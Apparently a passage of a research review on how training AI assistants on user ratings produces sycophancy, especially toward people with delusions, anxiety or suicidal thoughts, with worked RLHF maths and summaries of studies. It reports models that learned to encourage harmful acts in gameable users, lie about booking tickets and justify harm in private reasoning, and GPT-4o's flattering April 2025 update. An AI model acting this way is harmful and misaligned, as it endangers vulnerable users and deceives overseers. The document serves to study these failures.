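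In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had supported the poster. Each participant read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum users. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable.

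In both experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeing assistant's replies about 9% higher, a difference on the seven-point scale of 0.64 points for the imagined dispute (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97) and 0.46 for the real one (0.27 to 0.66). They also trusted the agreeing assistant 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But it left them more convinced that they were right, by 62% in the imagined dispute and 25% in the real one. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28% in the imagined dispute and 10% in the real one.

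The participants called the agreeing assistant objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the disagreeing one, so they were not knowingly choosing flattery. In the added experiment, 801 people read replies labelled as coming from a person or an AI, and agreement had much the same effect on their judgement under either label. Developers can't expect people's ratings to separate agreement from fairness if people can't tell the two apart in a quarrel with a relative.

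But the real-conflict experiment compared two extremes. The disagreeing assistant treated every participant's behaviour as unjustified, even though nobody had established that the participant was in the wrong. A person might reasonably rate such a reply low. The man who fears his neighbours needs a reply that takes his fear seriously without confirming his belief, and Cheng and colleagues did not test that kind of reply.

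### The gap between accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one, which they called the objective version, to put accuracy before agreement, and gave another no special instructions. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. All four answered 53–54% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test. On a different set of questions, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, their results differed widely.

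Two hundred people in the United States each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of the assistant. They rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each version was rated than the objective version, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Lead in respect | Lead in satisfaction |
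|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The version that best withstood pressure was the least liked, although people often say they want an AI to be truthful. Users also trusted it 0.52 points less than the version without special instructions.

Participants did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which itself agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time on three tests. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. If the result holds, ratings from similar users would not make an ordinary assistant much more sycophantic, but they would not correct a very sycophantic one either. The preference model test supports the same conclusion.

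Participants were also less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, which they liked least, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. The evidence for a difference across the four versions weakened once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Losing some confidence would be a good outcome for a person with a delusion.

Tone may explain much of the gap. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective version to be respectful but also to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise, and the sycophantic versions to be warm. They acknowledge that they can't separate a dislike of disagreement from a dislike of bluntness. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so no participant preferred a wrong answer to a right one. In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails with the assistant's feedback, and their final drafts were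 about equally good whichever version they used.

### How far the results apply to people in crisis

None of the experiments specifically recruited people who were in crisis or held a delusion. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid causing distress. They found that personality, age and attitudes to AI made little difference to the main effects, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. That conclusion covers only the traits they measured, which did not include psychosis, compulsive anxiety or suicidal thoughts.

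The results apply best to the man who fears his neighbours. Replies confirming the plot he suspects would fit Sharma and colleagues' most serious grade for distorted beliefs, and research on delusions gives reasons to expect him to reward agreement at least as strongly as other people do. But the published thumbs-up rate combines severe cases with moderate ones, which include much milder replies, such as those that fail to challenge a misperception. The moderate cases may account for most of the approval.

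The grades measure the wrong thing for the woman who fears cancer, because a reply that truthfully calls cancer very unlikely counts as accurate information and would receive the lowest risk grade, even on the fortieth night she asks. The experiments tested agreement with an opinion, but she wants someone to contradict her fear, so they don't fit her case well. They also fit poorly with a depressed person who prefers criticism.

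Some of the replies graded as risky could be good ones in a suicidal crisis. An assistant telling people what to do counts as a warning sign in the grading, but a person in immediate danger may need to be told to call someone now. Sharma and colleagues themselves write that immediate safety should come before supporting the user's independence in such cases. A thumbs-up for a firm instruction to get help would be a sound rating, so we can't use the thumbs data to estimate how often people in crisis reward help with a harmful plan.

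We also don't know who chooses to rate. People may rate mainly after very good or very bad conversations, and someone in acute distress may not rate at all. Each rating also covers the whole conversation, so a man who spent an hour discussing his neighbours and ten minutes fixing his router may have given a high rating because of the help with the router.

### What a direct study would need

Sharma and colleagues also graded users' vulnerability in the rated conversations, and by November 2025 about 4% of these conversations showed moderate vulnerability. They didn't publish a thumbs-up rate for those users. As a first step, Anthropic could use the data it already holds to compare risky conversations with others among vulnerable users, month by month. This would show whether approval of risky replies is stronger, weaker or absent in this group, but not what the same people would have thought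 of a different reply.

To find that out, researchers would have to recruit people with delusions or compulsive anxiety, along with a comparison group, and show them several replies to the same message. For the man's question about his neighbours, one reply could agree with him, another could acknowledge his fear without endorsing the belief, and a third could only refer him to a doctor. Clinicians would need to judge the replies beforehand, and the researchers would have to match them for warmth and length so that a reply that disagreed wasn't rated low for sounding cold. For compulsive anxiety, the researchers would have to run the study over many nights and count how often people came back with the same question.

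Participants would also need to rate the same replies again once the state had passed. A day might be long enough after a brief crisis, but a delusion can last for months. People also change their minds about replies for ordinary reasons, so the comparison group would have to rate twice at the same interval. Suppose 15% of that group's ratings reversed and 30% of the vulnerable group's did. If each person rated one reply, a study would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a smaller difference would require many more.

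Researchers could not ethically offer a suicidal person real help with a plan, or repeatedly confirm someone's delusion, to see how they rated the replies. They could ask people who have recovered to rate replies in their own old chat logs, but those ratings would come after the crisis. With suicidal people, they could safely compare a bare refusal with one that keeps the conversation going, and ask people to explain their choice.

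## Why more ratings from vulnerable users do not correct the reward

A developer might collect more ratings from people in crisis or with delusions instead of running such a study. This helps if the existing ratings are too few to show which reply people prefer. But if these people tend to prefer the harmful reply, a larger sample only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

### Too few ratings, or ratings that lean one way

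Collecting more ratings averages out random error, which statisticians call variance, but not constant error, which they call bias. A cook whose kitchen scale readings vary by a few grams can weigh the flour ten times and take the average, but if the scale reads 50 grams heavy, the average will be 50 grams heavy too. Some people press the wrong button or have no strong view, and with enough ratings these accidents cancel out. But if most people with a certain delusion prefer the reply that confirms it, their errors lean the same way and don't cancel out.

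Ordinary annotators' ratings can also be skewed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

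Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency over time as one sign of a genuine preference. Asking users to rate the same reply again later could catch a rating that someone gave while suicidal, if the intent had passed by then. This check would probably miss the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, because he may give the same rating every week for as long as the delusion lasts.

### From comparisons to a reward, and from the reward to a model

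Each comparison in the preference data consists of a conversation x, a reply that the rater chose and a reply that the rater rejected. Developers train the reward model to make the following sum, taken over all comparisons, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier, turned into a training target. If many people compare the same replies A and B in the same conversation, and a share p of them choose A, the loss is smallest when

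r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward gap therefore depends only on the share of raters who choose A.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the basis of their analysis, is

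π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the chance that the starting model writes reply y, π is the chance after training, and Z(x) makes the chances add up to 1. A smaller λ lets the reward move the model further. Real training only approximates this result.

With just two possible replies, the two formulas combine into a simple rule:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

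When λ is 0.5, training multiplies the model's odds of writing A by the square of the raters' odds of choosing it. A moderate preference among raters can therefore produce a large change in the model's behaviour.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose reply A tells the man that his neighbours are plotting against him, while reply B acknowledges his fear without agreeing that there is a plot. The starting model writes A 10% of the time and B 90%, and λ is 0.5. People giving state-driven ratings choose A 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30%.

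If the developer trains only on the other people's ratings, the reward gap is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The odds of A start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by (3/7)², or about 0.18. They fall to 1 to 49, so the assistant writes A about 2% of the time.

The developer then collects many more ratings from people with delusions, until 90% of the ratings in such conversations are state-driven. The share choosing A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%. The reward gap is now ln 3, or about 1.10, and training multiplies the odds of A by 3², or 9. The odds rise from 1:9 to even, so the assistant confirms the plot half the time.

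| State-driven share of ratings | Raters choosing A | Reward gap | A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 2% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 20% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.10 | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 64% |

Once state-driven ratings pass 40% of the total, the gap changes sign, and training makes A more common than it was in the starting model instead of rarer. If the developer started another round from the model that writes A half the time, with the same ratings and penalty, the new model would write A 90% of the time.

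Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same mix of people only makes the estimate more precise. With 100 independent comparisons, the observed share choosing A would usually fall between about 67% and 83%, and the trained assistant would write A between 30% and 74% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, these ranges narrow to 72–78% and 43–57%, but they are still centred around 75% and 50%.

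The result depends on the invented preferences. If people with the delusion chose A only 45% of the time, no number of their ratings would turn the gap positive. If other people chose A 60% of the time, the reward would favour A even without state-driven ratings. The experiments on everyday conflicts suggest that people without delusions can also prefer agreement, though nobody has measured how they would rate a reply like A.

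### Why a small share of users gives no protection

Millions of ordinary ratings do not outweigh those of a few people in crisis, because the reward r(x, y) for a reply y depends on the conversation x. A rating of a soup recipe is weak evidence about how to answer someone who says he is being watched, so the reward for that answer depends mostly on who rates the replies in conversations like his. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 rated conversations concern a plot by neighbours, and that 9 of those 10 raters believe in the plot. These 9 make up 0.009% of all raters but 90% of the raters in those conversations. In training experiments with simulated users, a model learned to single out the users who rewarded harmful replies even when they were only 2% of the total.

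With only ten conversations about plots, though, a reward model would still rely mostly on what other people liked in other conversations. If those people preferred honest replies, this would give people with delusions some protection. Adding thousands of ratings from people with delusions would remove that protection, because the reward model would no longer have to rely on other conversations.

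A small group of raters does have little influence if nothing in the conversation reveals their state. The man might ask only whether he should move house, as thousands of other people do. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a missing fact "hidden context". They prove that the reward model then ranks replies by their Borda count, the average chance that a reply is preferred to another, taken over all raters. If there are only two replies, the one most raters choose ranks higher.

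Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Ratings from this majority teach the assistant to stop mentioning a grant for low-income students, who need to hear about it. The poorer students are harmed because their ratings were right but were outvoted. When a few users give ratings driven by their mental state, outvoting them would prevent harm. But people who describe a plot against them, ask again about cancer or want help with a suicide plan often reveal their state in their messages, so their ratings can strongly affect replies to similar messages.

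Some training methods protect minorities by giving more weight to the least satisfied group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size, even with unlimited data. It proposes training for the group with the lowest reward instead. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes a related method that focuses on the group whose preferences the model fits worst. Both methods use a group's own ratings to measure how well the model serves that group. This makes sense when a minority simply prefers shorter replies, as in one of the *MaxMin-RLHF* experiments. But if the group is people with delusions, a refusal to confirm the plot would count as poor service, and training could push A towards 64%, the rate that their ratings alone would produce.

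### When training makes agreement more common

A real assistant can write countless replies, and some that agree with the user will score better than others. Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for when training increases agreement with a false belief. Let g be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's replies. If the agreeing replies have a higher average e^(r/λ) than the others, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common.

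In the worked example with 90% state-driven ratings, e^(r/λ) is 9 for A if we set it to 1 for B. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 0.72, and Z is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase of 0.40, which takes A from 10% to 50%, as before. The increase also depends on the starting model, through the factor 0.1 × 0.9. If the starting model wrote A only 1% of the time, the same ratings would raise A to about 8%.

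When the penalty is strong enough that training changes the model only slightly, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the penalty is weaker, a few replies with extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of correcting replies score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing replies then average 1 and correcting replies average 0.15. Training with λ = 1 makes agreement more common, but training with the weaker penalty λ = 0.5 makes it less common, because the few excellent corrections gain so much weight. A few high-scoring agreeing replies can likewise make agreement more common even when agreeing replies have the lower average. A developer who compares only average scores may therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will increase.

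Shapira and colleagues then trace the average gap to the raters. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the developer has unlimited data, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one, so more ratings from the same people cannot remove it. Because the gap averages log-odds instead of counting wins, a few agreeing replies that almost everyone rejects can outweigh many that raters narrowly prefer.

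They tested the theory on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct them, and publicly available reward models scored all 128. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-N sampling to another model's replies, as in the test of Anthropic's preference model. A larger N made the kept reply more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the rest.

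The test supports the predicted direction of change, but the reward models preferred correction on most prompts. The different instructions may also have affected tone, which the researchers did not fully control for. And a user who is unsure about a trivia question is very different from someone with a delusion.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the message and rates the replies, because the rater may share the mistake in the message. The man is an extreme case, since he writes the claim, is certain it is true and then rates the reply.

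### A penalty for agreement

To stop training from increasing agreement, Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount c from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief:

c = max{0, λ ln(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) among the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The value of c is zero if training would reduce agreement anyway, and otherwise just large enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. They prove that this method gives the model closest to what training would have produced without the penalty, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. The assistant can therefore keep most of what it learned from the ratings about other things, such as clear writing.

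In the worked example, the penalty c is 0.5 × ln 9, or ln 3, which exactly cancels the reward gap and returns A to 10%. Training on other people's ratings would have brought A down to 2%. Reaching 2% with a penalty would require raising it to ln 7, or about 1.95, and nothing in the state-driven ratings would lead a developer to choose that number.

The method also needs a program that can detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often imply their beliefs, that mild endorsement can look neutral, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They prove their result mathematically but leave testing the penalty to future work. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made the selected replies less sycophantic.

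Someone must also decide which beliefs are false, and the developer can't check whether a particular man's neighbours are spying on him. The penalty for agreeing with false beliefs also wouldn't help the woman who asks about cancer every night, because a reply that calls cancer very unlikely doesn't agree with her fear. A suicide plan isn't true or false, so the developer would need a separate penalty for helping with one.

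### An audit for the effect of a rater's state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines a similar problem among paid annotators, some of whom may spend long shifts reading about abuse, violence or self-harm with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that the strain could lead these annotators to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional affirmation and delay practical help. The paper reports no measured effect.

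Their model of how a state enters the data fits users as well. If p₀ is the share of raters who would normally choose a reply, δ is the change caused by the state and f is the fraction of ratings given in that state, then

observed share = p₀ + fδ

In the worked example, this is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. The number of ratings does not appear in the formula.

Even a small shift in how often raters choose a reply can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a shift from 50% to 53%, which creates a reward gap of about 0.12. This gap multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by 1.27 when λ = 0.5 and by about 3.3 when λ = 0.1.

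Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also make similar errors. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within each group, and their ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The average shift stays the same, but a developer who treats the ratings as 1,000 independent opinions will be far too confident in the result. Treating 200 ratings from one man about the same suspicion as independent would create similar overconfidence.

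Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that annotators will favour unconditional affirmation more as their exposure to distressing material grows. Testing this would require companies' private records. In the trained models, they expect the effect to be strongest in replies to people who are distressed or lonely and weakest in replies to neutral questions. Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on the distressing prompts. Affected models should also offer more affirmation for each suggestion of practical help, and give fewer formulaic refusals when a message falls between a safety risk and a plea for support.

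The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety situations. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as how soon emotional affirmation appears and how often the model refers the user elsewhere. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to pilot the audit on versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, from three successive stages of its training. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of these stages, so the pilot could also show whether an AI judge passes on such a style.

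A positive result would show that the measures can detect differences between the versions, but not that strained annotators caused them. Companies may deliberately make an assistant warm, and its other training data may affect its tone. To establish the cause, researchers would need either a controlled experiment or records of what individual annotators had seen and how their ratings changed.

Developers usually check a reward model by seeing how well it predicts ratings held out of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that this check cannot reveal the raters' bias if the same raters supplied the held-out ratings. In the worked example, a reward model trained on the mostly state-driven ratings predicts that people will choose A and is right 75% of the time. One trained on other people's ratings predicts B and is right 25% of the time. A developer who relied on this check would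 keep the first model, which favours confirming the plot.

### Needing the conversations without needing the ratings

Every comparison contains a conversation and a label that records which reply the rater preferred. The shortage of data from people in vulnerable states is largely a shortage of conversations. Developers need to know how a man describes a plot he believes in after a week without sleep, or how a frightened person reacts to a hotline message, and annotators who invent such messages will miss much of this. But developers can train on the man's real conversation and have someone else choose the better reply, instead of using his rating as the label.

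*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows why it is important for different people to rate the same kind of conversation. When users both write the prompts and rate the replies, their circumstances influence the prompts and the ratings. A reward model may then be unable to separate the effect of how well a reply suited the conversation from the effect of who rated it.

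One study used a dataset of ordinary requests for help and attempts to provoke harmful replies. Simulated raters judged the replies either for helpfulness or for harmlessness. In one condition, the helpfulness raters saw only ordinary requests, and the harmlessness raters saw only attempts to provoke harmful replies. When a rater's aim did not match the prompt, all three reward models trained on this data had an accuracy just below 55%, little better than guessing. Their accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. The reward models were given each rater's aim, whereas a developer usually has to guess what state a user is in.

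If only people who believe in a plot rate replies about plots, the data contain no direct evidence of what anyone else would prefer in those conversations. Ratings of the same conversations from other people would provide that evidence. In the worked example, replacing the state-driven ratings with these lowers A from 50% to 2% without removing any conversations.

That improvement depends on the other raters choosing well. If they also prefer the agreeing reply, changing who rates will not help, which is one reason to consider clinicians or people who have recovered as raters. New raters also need enough context. To judge a reassuring reply about cancer, they would have to know that the woman asks every night, but they would not see this because Anthropic keeps rated conversations separate from a user's other chats.

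A rating can be useful even if it isn't used as a label. A thumbs-down on a scripted hotline message could prompt a reviewer to read the exchange, judge whether the complaint was justified and label the replies accordingly.

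## What happened when models were trained on such ratings

The worked example assumed how people with a delusion would rate two replies and calculated the effect of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the ratings of simulated users, including some they called "gameable", who rated harmful replies highly. Companies have also trained models on real people's ratings, with milder effects that are harder to trace to any one group of users.

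### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues simulated the users because repeatedly releasing a worsening assistant to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. For the therapy conversations, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent thousands of people who bring a problem to a chatbot therapist. The problems covered 12 topics, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence, but not delusions or suicide. Each conversation opened with notes on the person's history and character, then a message from them.

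The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model from Meta. In each round of training, it replied to a new batch of messages. A second copy of Llama played the users and rated every reply from 1 to 10. To imitate people who rate only very good or very bad conversations, the researchers kept the top sixteenth of the replies as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single rated replies instead of comparisons, to make the assistant more likely to write replies like the thumbs-up examples and less likely to write replies like the thumbs-down ones. The updated assistant began the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

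In the first experiment, every therapy user was gameable. These users strongly wanted to do something harmful and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. Meta had trained Llama to avoid harmful replies, and at the start it almost never encouraged these users. Within a few rounds it began to encourage them, and its replies grew more extreme as training went on. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell and wanted someone to tell her this was okay. The trained assistant called her plan clever and told her she was "just borrowing against your future winnings".

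The speed of the change surprised the researchers, because the algorithm can only reinforce replies that the assistant happens to write. They suggest that the algorithm is good at detecting small differences. A slightly more supportive reply earns a slightly higher rating, so the next round starts from a slightly more supportive assistant. If each round doubled the odds of a harmful reply, odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about even after ten rounds.

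### When only 2% of users were gameable

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user of a chatbot therapist would reward harmful advice, so they mixed gameable users, who did reward it, with others who rated encouragement of harmful behaviour poorly and good advice well. The notes on each user implied that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

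Encouragement received a high rating and became a thumbs-up example when it followed notes about a gullible person, but received a low rating when the notes described an independent person. An assistant that encouraged everybody would have lost the approval of 98% of users, and one that encouraged nobody would have missed the highest ratings from the other 2%. The policy with the highest reward was therefore to use the notes to treat the two groups differently.

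The researchers checked this by changing only the character traits in the notes. They gave an assistant trained with 10% gameable users a message from a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to use it again to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the assistant urged him to take the drug. When the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the assistant praised him for staying clean and suggested other ways to cope.

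Because the word "gullible" might make gameable users too easy to identify, the researchers also tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one version, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users preferred red and the others blue. The assistant learned to encourage the users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible had made the assistant more careful at first. When they removed the notes altogether, the assistant could still tell the groups apart from a single message if the difference was fairly clear, and from two exchanges if it was subtle.

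They also gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the assistant could identify a gameable user only from how the conversation went. The assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Similar mistakes could happen with real people, because someone who wants help doubting a frightening belief may describe it in much the same words as someone who wants it confirmed. An assistant that had learned to associate those words with approval could confirm the belief for both.

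The messages of the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him contain a much stronger cue than a favourite colour, and an assistant could respond to that cue without knowing what a delusion is. But unlike a lasting trait such as gullibility, the cue would disappear if he recovered and asked about a recipe.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained assistants two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether the assistant's accuracy on 1,070 quiz questions changes when a user suggests a right or wrong answer. The second measures whether its feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the assistant completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each.

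Training often had no effect on the test scores, even when every user had been gameable. When 2% of users in the therapy conversations were gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's. The tests included no patients whose notes or messages resembled those of gameable users, so they never triggered the harmful behaviour. An average over many ordinary prompts would also hide a change that affects very few conversations.

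No user appeared twice in training, so the assistants had not just memorised particular conversations. The harmful behaviour carried over to topics left out of training and sometimes to very different tasks. For example, an assistant trained to give advice about risky behaviour also lied to users about whether it had booked their tickets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, easily recognised the harmful therapy replies when the researchers showed it conversations like those used in training, so a suitable test could have found the problem. The developer has such conversations, which outside testers usually lack.

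Reading the assistant's reasoning could also mislead a tester. When the researchers told it to explain its goals in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but the assistant still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. This reasoning may not reflect how a model produces a reply, and the researchers had pressed the assistant very hard to give reasons. But a reviewer looking for signs of bad intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern.

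### Larger models were safer in one setting and more harmful in another

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings to find out which models are most at risk. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each three times per setting. Half the users were gameable. Llama again predicted how satisfied each user would be, while GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour. They measured harm as the largest gap during training between the scores for gameable users and those for other users.

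The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size matched their ranking by harm. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model was always more harmful than a smaller one, and −1 would mean that it was always less harmful.

| Setting | Model's role | Cue that a user is gameable | Correlation of size with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Therapist | Character traits in the notes | −0.84 |
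| Advice | General assistant | Message that seeks approval | +0.81 |
| Politics | General assistant | Firm political views in the message | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting but more harmful in the advice setting, even though users in both were considering something harmful, such as drinking or smoking. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice setting step by step to make it more like the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Adding notes about the users' vulnerability made a small and unreliable difference. When the researchers also gave gameable and non-gameable users messages in the same style, so that gameable users no longer sounded as if they wanted approval, the larger models became the safer ones, much as in the therapy setting.

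Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at noticing a therapist's role or a direct statement that someone is vulnerable, which makes them cautious, but also better at detecting that a user wants approval and learning to supply it. People in crisis mostly use general-purpose assistants, which resemble the advice setting, and nobody tells the model that they are vulnerable. A message about a plot or a wish to die might itself be a clear enough warning to make a large model cautious, but the study did not test such messages.

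Earlier safety training, not size alone, protected the larger therapy models. Two models of about 7 billion parameters that had only gone through pre-training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. Safety training had made harmful replies so rare that the algorithm had little to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compared five replies to the same message. The KTO procedure used by Williams and colleagues picked the best of 160 replies to different messages, so a rare harmful reply had a better chance of being reinforced. This may partly explain why they found that harm increased even in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

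### High ratings without harmful advice

Safe replies to gameable users could earn high ratings, though not always as high as harmful ones. Eshuijs and colleagues looked at the ten highest-rated replies that each model gave to gameable therapy users. Some of these replies strongly encouraged the harmful behaviour, but larger models generally earned high ratings with much less encouragement. Within each model family, however, the model with the highest ratings was also the most harmful.

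The researchers then examined what the simulated users had rewarded in more than 15,000 replies. In the therapy setting, the degree of encouragement explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings. Adding simple features of the text raised this to 24%. The simulated users gave lower ratings to refusals, replies full of warnings and advice to see a professional, and higher ratings to replies that asked them questions. In the political setting, agreement with the user's views explained 65% of the variation by itself.

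Part of this pattern came from the instructions for the simulated therapy users, which said that they hated scripted replies and refusals to engage, so they predictably rated these low. The low figure for encouragement may also reflect how rarely the models encouraged harm in that setting, so it doesn't prove that the users cared little about encouragement. Given this result, a reply might still please a gameable user without doing harm. For example, an assistant could ask the frightened man what happened last night instead of confirming the plot or only telling him to see a doctor.

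### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in the widely used ChatGPT, and later withdrew the update. According to OpenAI, the update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

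Adding a training signal can weaken another even if the older one stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank reply one point above an agreeable one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable reply two points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank reply scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 − 0.4). If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the agreeable reply scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 − 0.6), and training favors it even though neither signal's scores have changed.

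OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and people seemed to like the update in a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test. But the trial's measures included thumbs ratings, which the company had just trained the model to earn, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

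The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

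This account supports the general claim that users' approval can make an assistant more sycophantic, but it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and named several changes that may have acted together. It didn't mention ratings from people in crisis or with delusions. Those ratings may have played no part, because ordinary users also tend to prefer agreement. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update once without the thumbs signal and once with it but without ratings from conversations where the user showed signs of being vulnerable.

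### Training on real users' hearts

Meta isolated the effect of one kind of user rating much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly to earn the heart, or "Love", reactions that users can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight of this reward, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

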